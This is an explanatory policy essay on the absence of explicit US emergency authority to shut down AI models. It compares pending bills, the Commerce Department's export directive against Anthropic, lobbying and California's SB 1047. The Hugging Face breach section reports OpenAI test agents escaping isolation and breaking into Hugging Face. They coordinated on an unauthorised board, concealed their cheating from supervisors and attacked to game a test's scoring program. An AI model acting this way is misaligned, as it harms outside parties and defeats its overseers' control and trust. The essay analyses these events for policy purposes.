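# Why US law contains no explicit emergency authority over AI

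## What explicit emergency authority would be, and what the law has instead

Explicit emergency authority over artificial intelligence is a power in an AI statute that lets a named official order a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model when a stated trigger is met. No US official holds it. Regulators in some other industries have a similar power. In March 2019, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes abroad. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress have introduced bills to create such a power over AI, but Congress has enacted none.

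The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which bills usually define by the computing power or money used to train them. A handful of companies make these models, and events involving two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, brought the subject to Congress in the summer of 2026. In June the Commerce Department used an export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Anadolu Agency reported. The same week, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

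### The five parts of the power

Explicit emergency authority over AI needs a named official, a trigger, a list of permitted orders, a penalty and a review process. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, has all five.

Naming an official matters because a company has to know whose instructions bind it. The bill names the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence arm, and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

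The bill's trigger is a "covered incident". Before acting, the secretary would have to determine that one has occurred, so a well-founded fear of one would not be enough. There are four kinds: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; concealment of a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator never intended. Only the second kind requires deaths or economic damage. Events inside structured testing do not count.

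The secretary could order the company, in proportion to the incident, to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Any such binding order is a shutdown order, even if it only limits the model. The company would carry it out itself. Anadolu Agency noted that officials would have neither access to developers' servers nor a master switch.

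Defiance would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day. A company that just met the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year from the technology would take in about $1.4 million a day from it. The fine could be ruinous for that company but much less so for the largest developers.

The bill provides for review only after an order is issued. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request does not suspend the order. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Any petition to the federal appeals court in Washington must be filed within 60 days of the order. People disagree about how much protection a developer deserves before its product is shut down, but a statute that allowed no review would be much cruder than this bill.

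### Reporting, off-switches and testing

Several other measures get mistaken for emergency authority, including duties to report incidents and powers to investigate them. A reporting duty gives the government information but no means of intervening. The AI Kill Switch Act includes such a duty and gives a company 15 days to report after it becomes aware of an incident, which is slow if the secretary has no other way of finding out. The ROOT CAUSE Act, one of four bills that House Republicans introduced in November, would set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including AI-related ones. The board could neither regulate nor enforce anything, as ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains.

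A duty to keep a technical off-switch requires a company to be able to stop its model, but the company still decides whether to do so unless another provision takes that decision away. Lieu and Moran's bill contains both the off-switch duty and the emergency power, in separate subsections, but its official title mentions only the off-switch. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cite polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence of public support for the off-switch duty, but it doesn't show how many of those voters would want a cabinet secretary to decide when a company must use the switch.

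Pre-release testing comes closest to emergency authority, because a strict enough test can keep a model off the market. Testing is currently voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require review by the National Security Agency, and deployment would generally depend on the developer adopting the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But that review would apply only when a model is released, or re-released after a substantial change, while emergency authority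 is meant for a model that passed its tests and then behaved unexpectedly with millions of people already using it.

### What a president could try today

Without a dedicated statute, a president facing a dangerous model would have to look for authority in older laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, to block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. It fits poorly with an American model serving American customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main purpose is to get things made, lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders and direct scarce materials towards national defence. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations in war and certain other emergencies, and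 wire networks in war or under threat of war. Export control law, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology reaches foreigners. None of these laws mentions AI models or provides for an order to shut one down.

Export control is the one of these powers that officials have used. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do freely. The letter covered access by any foreign national, in any country, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive covered even its own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. On 26 June Lutnick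 exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department withdrew the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick imposed a licence requirement for foreigners, not a shutdown. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. A developer that could do so might have obeyed the same letter and kept serving its American customers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to two provisions, one on interim controls for emerging technologies and one on exports that risk reaching foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had told industry in three advisory opinions, still on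 its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it exceeds the department's statutory authority.

People disagree about whether an improvised route like this is good enough, but neither the company that received the directive nor the sponsors of the House bill were satisfied with it. Anthropic objected to the directive and, in the same statement, repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Lieu's office complained that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that, unless the government considers broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to work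 with.

### How a bill becomes law, and where the bills stand

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to one or more committees. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a markup, the session at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills get no further because the chair never schedules a markup. A majority of House members can force a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition, but this rarely succeeds. The majority party's leaders then control which bills reach the House floor, where a simple majority is enough to pass them. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

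Each of these stages is a veto point, where one person or group can stop a bill that has plenty of support elsewhere. The November 2026 midterm elections removed some of these veto points for Democrats but not others. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Those majorities are enough to choose every committee chair, but they fall short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and well short of the 290 House votes needed to override a veto if every member votes.

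Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Their sponsors therefore have only the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, to pass them. Sponsors in a hurry try to attach their measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the defence authorization act. Three bills to tighten controls on sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China took this route in early December. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach them, and the last consent they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

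The shutdown power has no such vehicle yet. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session. There were no reports of a vote in the following week. Democrat Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a wider oversight bill from her and Republican Jay Obernolte. Senate negotiators had a draft in September that included a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls AI a national emergency, plans to revive his own bill in January. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes a general suspension of advanced development until regulators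 set safety requirements, which is much broader than a power to respond to a particular incident.

On 3 December, US administration officials met with the AI companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments do not give officials the power to order a model shut down.

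### The puzzle

The House bill has not left committee, although its prospects seemed good. Its two lead sponsors come from different parties, and by late October it had twelve cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. It also followed the Hugging Face breach, an unusually vivid example of what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden harm or near miss that pushes a problem up the agenda. Inattention to AI is a poor explanation for the delay, since the same committee was promoting the four Republican bills on AI and cyber threats in November. But the delay may not mean much, because the bill is little more than four months old, an election fell during that time, and most bills never leave committee.

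Observers offer half a dozen overlapping explanations. The way to tell them apart is to check each one's predictions against the record.

If industry opposition is the cause, companies should have lobbied against a shutdown power in particular, and later drafts should have weakened the provisions they opposed. Anthropic's June statement complicates this explanation. If the partisan turn against AI safety in 2024–2025 is the cause, few Republicans should support such a power, and a bill's prospects should change with control of Congress. If competition with China is the cause, Congress should restrict what China can buy while leaving American developers alone. The progress of the chip bills fits that pattern, but it could also mean that Congress finds export controls easier to agree on.

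If the obstacle is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, members of Congress may agree about safety and still deadlock over whether states keep their own rules. The AI Kill Switch Act is a useful test of this explanation because it has no general preemption clause. It should either move more easily than bills that have one, or lack the votes of members who won't support any federal law without preemption. If the obstacle is distrust of the power itself, people should object to who would hold it and how they might abuse it, including people who otherwise favour regulation.

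The ordinary workings of Congress are possibly the hardest explanation to rule out. If they are the cause, bipartisan AI bills without a shutdown power should stall too. One such bill is Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors. It went to a House committee in May 2025 and had not had a markup by late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported.

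## The bills that would create the power, and how far each has got

For about three years, the main federal proposals on frontier models dealt with licensing and testing. In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) published a short framework that would have required companies to register powerful general-purpose models with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before release and report incidents. The framework had no emergency power, though the oversight body could presumably have withdrawn licences.

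In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* reprints the group's announcement. The act was a model bill, a draft that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it, and no member did. It combined a permit system with emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work, and it was the only early proposal with real emergency authority. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review the most powerful models before release for biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

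Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to give code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, welcomed the disclosures because they would give the government a much better view of what companies were building. But the ban on release applies only to developers that don't take part, so a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model even after a bad result. The department would also have to draw up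 options for permanent oversight, including nationalisation, but the bill would not give it the power to order a shutdown in the meantime. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is 15 pages long in the version written for introduction and posted on Lieu's website. The emergency power takes up fewer than three of those pages.

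The bill would cover a company that offers others an AI system through a hosted service or something similar, if it meets two financial thresholds. The computing power behind the system would have to cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company must have taken in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figures, a newcomer could sell access to a very capable model for months before the bill applied to it. A company that only publishes model weights for others to download might also escape, since a download is hard to describe as a hosted service.

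The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Each time, the secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the systems' national security capabilities and how companies release their model weights. The secretary, who would also hold the shutdown power, would therefore have a large say in which companies it covers.

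The requirement that a covered incident has already occurred can be met even if nobody has come to harm. It would be enough, for example, for a model in public use to have hidden an action from its developer's monitoring software.

The requirement matters more when people misuse a model. In June, by Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Without them, the model could find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On those facts, nobody had died or lost $100 million, and the model had not pursued a goal of its own or hidden anything, so the AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed an order. This is awkward for the sponsors, since Lieu's office used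 the episode to argue for a clear shutdown power.

Another part of the bill covers risks that have not yet turned into incidents. When writing the rules on off-switches, the secretary must consider requiring graduated measures for use if there is evidence of a "credible risk". These measures might include slowing the model's responses, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. But the secretary could not order a company to use them until an incident had occurred.

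A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. Because the company would still have the weights, it could restart the model later.

The bill sets no time limit on an order and does not require the secretary to lift one when the danger has passed. A company must go to court within 60 days of the order, so one that fixed the problem in the third month would have no procedure for getting the order lifted. The bill also doesn't specify how strong the secretary's evidence must be or set a deadline for the court to rule.

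Companies that break the rules on off-switches or reporting would face fines of up to $2 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an emergency order. The secretary must give a company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine. A violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period applies to the whole section, including emergency orders, so a company whose off-switch failed in an emergency could argue that it had a month to repair it.

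Roll Call reported that two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill when it came out. Both sponsors have since gained some influence. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, according to Broadband Breakfast. Moran is one of three chairs of a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members according to Lau and colleagues. Even so, the bill is still in committee.

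### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill, mostly concerns safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. Its emergency power, in Section 8, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

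- the model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could come later. Compared with the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill would let an official act earlier, but only against the prospect of a much larger harm. It would also cover more developers, because Section 8 applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue, and includes models that a company uses only internally.

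The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the secretary must share the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

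A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the secretary rules following a hearing, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes all 30 days allowed to rule, the secretary has five days left to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding on current facts each time. The secretary must lift an order once the risk has gone, and has 14 days to answer a developer who claims that it has.

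These deadlines protect developers much better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, but developers would have worse access to the courts. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on a claim that the statute is unconstitutional. If the secretary let a provisional order run for 45 days and never issued a final one, the developer might lose six weeks of business without ordinary review in court. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a company could petition the appeals court on the day of the order.

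The FRONTIER Act is also stricter about evasion. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Violations would carry civil fines of up to $10 million, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

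Under another clause, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. Restrictions imposed on that ground by another route would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause bears on the Anthropic episode, after which LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, wrote that Congress should act as soon as possible because the government had relied on ad hoc and potentially questionable powers, with no due process for the company. The clause would stop the government from using export law if its main worry was a catastrophe. Officials could still use export law if they had a different reason, and they could often find one, such as keeping a model away from a foreign army.

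The bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its future is unsettled because Trahan's rewrite would change the preemption clause and Obernolte has not signed on. Lau and colleagues list further changes to incident reporting and audits, and new disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors, but mention no change to the emergency orders. Trahan published an outline of the new version on 19 November but had not released its text a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported.

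### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's House partner on his bill is Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Crowell & Moring report that the two introduced it in both chambers that month.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set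 rules for reviewing models.

The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

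This is only partly explicit emergency authority. The agency could presumably order a company to remove a capability or destroy a system, but the ban and the pause would apply without any incident or finding of danger. The phrase "matches human performance across a broad range of tasks" in the first definition could describe some models already on sale, depending on which tasks and which humans the agency chose. In that case the bill would require the agency to shut down existing products.

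One other proposal, like the Senate negotiators' draft, is not yet a bill. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring. Like Sanders's proposal, it is closer to a general prohibition than to an emergency power.

The table compares the three bills that members have introduced.

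| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official** | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Commerce secretary | New cabinet-level AI agency |
| **Trigger** | A covered incident "has occurred" | A model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | None; the ban and pause apply from the start |
| **Orders** | Limit, suspend or shut down a model, with no time limit | Suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use, for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days | Agency supervises removal of dangerous capabilities and destruction of superintelligence |
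| **Review** | Secretary reconsiders within five days; appeals court in Washington | Hearing and ruling within 30 days of a request; district court in Washington after a final order | None in the sponsors' summary |
| **Penalty** | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |
| **Status** | House Homeland Security Committee | Trahan is rewriting it; Obernolte has not signed on | Introduced in both chambers; Sanders plans to revive it in January |

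### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is a hard case for these bills because it began inside one company's own test and ended in another company's live systems.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", the company wrote in a blog post that Roll Call quoted. OpenAI tested a GPT model and another model that it had not yet released. Each ran as many agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work on a task, so some accounts mention two models and others more than a thousand agents.

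OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they got out. They attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents also tried to hide their cheating and coordination. They acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

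Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on the test and had no particular interest in harming the company.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, moved to contain them and disclosed this the next day. For at least four days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public did not know whose models had carried out the attack. An official who wanted to order a shutdown during that time would have needed another source of information to know which company to send the order to.

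### Whether the bills would have reached it

The AI Kill Switch Act would almost certainly cover OpenAI. Whether it would cover the unreleased model is less clear, but the bill seems to include unreleased systems. It uses availability and revenue to decide which companies it covers, but defines a covered system by computing cost alone. If OpenAI qualifies because of its older commercial models, an unreleased model that cost enough to develop would also be covered. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the unreleased model.

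The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a structured test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was a response to that test. The government could reply that the test legally ended at the edge of the controlled environment. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and its systems were real. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, which gives OpenAI room to argue that the exclusion applies.

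I think the government has the better argument, but a secretary would be taking a legal risk in relying on it during an emergency.

If the exclusion did not apply, the attack would fairly easily meet the bill's other requirements. No one died, and no public report puts the damage near $100 million, but the agents' efforts to hide their actions look like concealment from a monitoring mechanism. The attack also fits the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes a system acting against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting.

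The sponsors, Lieu and Moran, probably left this gap because they drafted the bill before the breach became public. They introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. They seem to have written the exclusion so that companies could test dangerous behaviour without triggering a shutdown, which is sensible, but they don't seem to have considered tests in which that behaviour spreads beyond the test environment. They could fix this by limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

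The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers internal use, and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for tests. The definition includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and the agents did both. The size of the harm would be harder to establish, because the commerce secretary would have to find a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Many companies download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who tampered with those files could do damage far beyond one firm. But METR's account suggests that the agents were interested in a scoring program, not in sabotage. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, so the secretary could probably have justified one while the attack was under way.

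By 20 July OpenAI was containing the agents, which weakens any claim under the FRONTIER Act that a catastrophic risk was still present or impending. The AI Kill Switch Act would not have this problem, because it covers incidents that have already occurred. However, the homeland security secretary would still have had to keep the order in proportion to the immediacy of the incident, and a total shutdown would have been hard to defend by then. A narrower order would have made more sense under either bill. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows the secretary to tie a restriction to missing safeguards, so the order could have stopped OpenAI from running cyber tests until it had secured the test environment, without restricting ChatGPT.

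The bills also differ in how soon OpenAI would have had to report to the government. Counting from 20 July, its deadline would have been 4 August under the AI Kill Switch Act and 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, which allows 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public send in reports. Hugging Face could have done so a week earlier, although it could not have named the developer.

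### What $20 million a day means to a large developer

In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources in putting OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, or about $190 million a day (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). The maximum fine under the AI Kill Switch Act would equal a little over a tenth of that daily revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million fine for a single continuing violation would equal about a twentieth. The revenue figure is uncertain. A report in August had put it at just over $40 billion, or about $110 million a day, in which case the larger fine would equal about 18% of daily revenue.

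The fine may fail to deter the companies whose models worry Congress most. If a flagship model brought in $60 million a day and cost $30 million a day to run, shutting it down would lose the company $30 million a day, which is more than the fine. On money alone, the company would do better to keep the model running and pay.

Both bills also provide means of enforcement other than fines. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that ignored the resulting court order would risk contempt. The FRONTIER Act would make this quicker, because a court would have to order compliance once the government showed that a company had violated an emergency order or was about to. The act's prison terms would probably matter more than fines to the executives deciding whether to comply, because their company could pay a fine for them.

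## Industry opposition and its limits

One common explanation for missing regulation is that the companies it would bind oppose it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups so often get their way. When a policy would cost a few companies a great deal, each has good reason to pay for lobbyists. The people who would benefit are far more numerous, but each gains too little to make organising worthwhile. A shutdown power fits this pattern fairly well. A handful of developers would have to maintain off-switches, report incidents and risk losing their main product for weeks, while everyone else would get a somewhat lower chance of disaster.

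Developers are certain to face compliance costs, but they might never face an emergency order. If one did come, it would also affect their customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a business that relies on a model could lose it overnight unless it had another ready. Business customers might therefore join the opposition. Some developers, however, might prefer a statute with deadlines and appeals to a sudden letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

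Companies' general dislike of AI rules is weak evidence that they have kept emergency authority over AI out of US law, because a company can fight state laws or mandatory audits without having any view on emergency orders. Better evidence would be a letter, testimony or public statement against the power itself, or a draft bill in which sponsors weakened it after companies complained. Lobbying disclosures are less useful, because companies list the subjects they lobbied on but need not state which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about the latest filings.

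### California's SB 1047

The best record of companies fighting a shutdown provision comes from California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant it had to be able to stop training the model and stop running the model and any modified versions under its control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers.

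California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to keep an off-switch, but it would not have given any official emergency authority to order an immediate shutdown. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations, and a court might then have ordered a company to stop.

Much of the opposition to the off-switch came from people who publish model weights or build on them. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but it can't reach copies of published weights that other people have downloaded. Critics read the early text as making developers responsible for those copies anyway. In June 2024 Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement covered only copies under the developer's control.

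Even after the amendment, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August that the kill switch would damage open-source work, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that might disappear. By then the bill did not require anyone to be able to switch off a downloaded copy, so her objection is hard to reconcile with the text. A better argument was that open-weight developers could have faced legal claims over what other people did with modified versions of their models, and might have published fewer weights as a result.

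Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, warned that the bill would discourage open releases. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI, campaigned against it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should make rules of this kind. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

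The shutdown requirement survived all these amendments, and both houses passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Industry pressure may well have influenced his decision, but it is difficult to attribute the veto to the shutdown requirement, which he did not mention. Newsom's main objection also applies to the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, because they too use computing cost or computing operations to determine which models they cover.

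In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no shutdown requirement, and Newsom signed it. Companies were much more favourable this time. In a letter to colleagues, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) noted that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, that OpenAI was "pleased" that it set a path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and that Meta called it a positive step.

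California's SB 53 left out the shutdown provision in its predecessor, SB 1047, which is the clearest case of such a provision being dropped after companies complained. But SB 53 also left out other things companies had disliked, including outside audits, so comparing the two bills can't show how much the shutdown provision mattered by itself.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Spending on AI lobbying has risen quickly. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

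Lobbying continued to grow in 2026. In the first quarter, 11 technology and AI companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to an analysis cited by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies. In the second quarter, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists, according to an analysis by Issue One.

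Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Both companies and the chipmaker Nvidia then set quarterly spending records between July and September. Filings show that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These amounts total $5.8 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

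By the end of September, Anthropic had spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in 2026, about 50% more than OpenAI. Its spending in the first six months exceeded its total for 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Yet Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, so it would probably be a mistake to infer from its higher spending that it resists a shutdown power more than OpenAI does.

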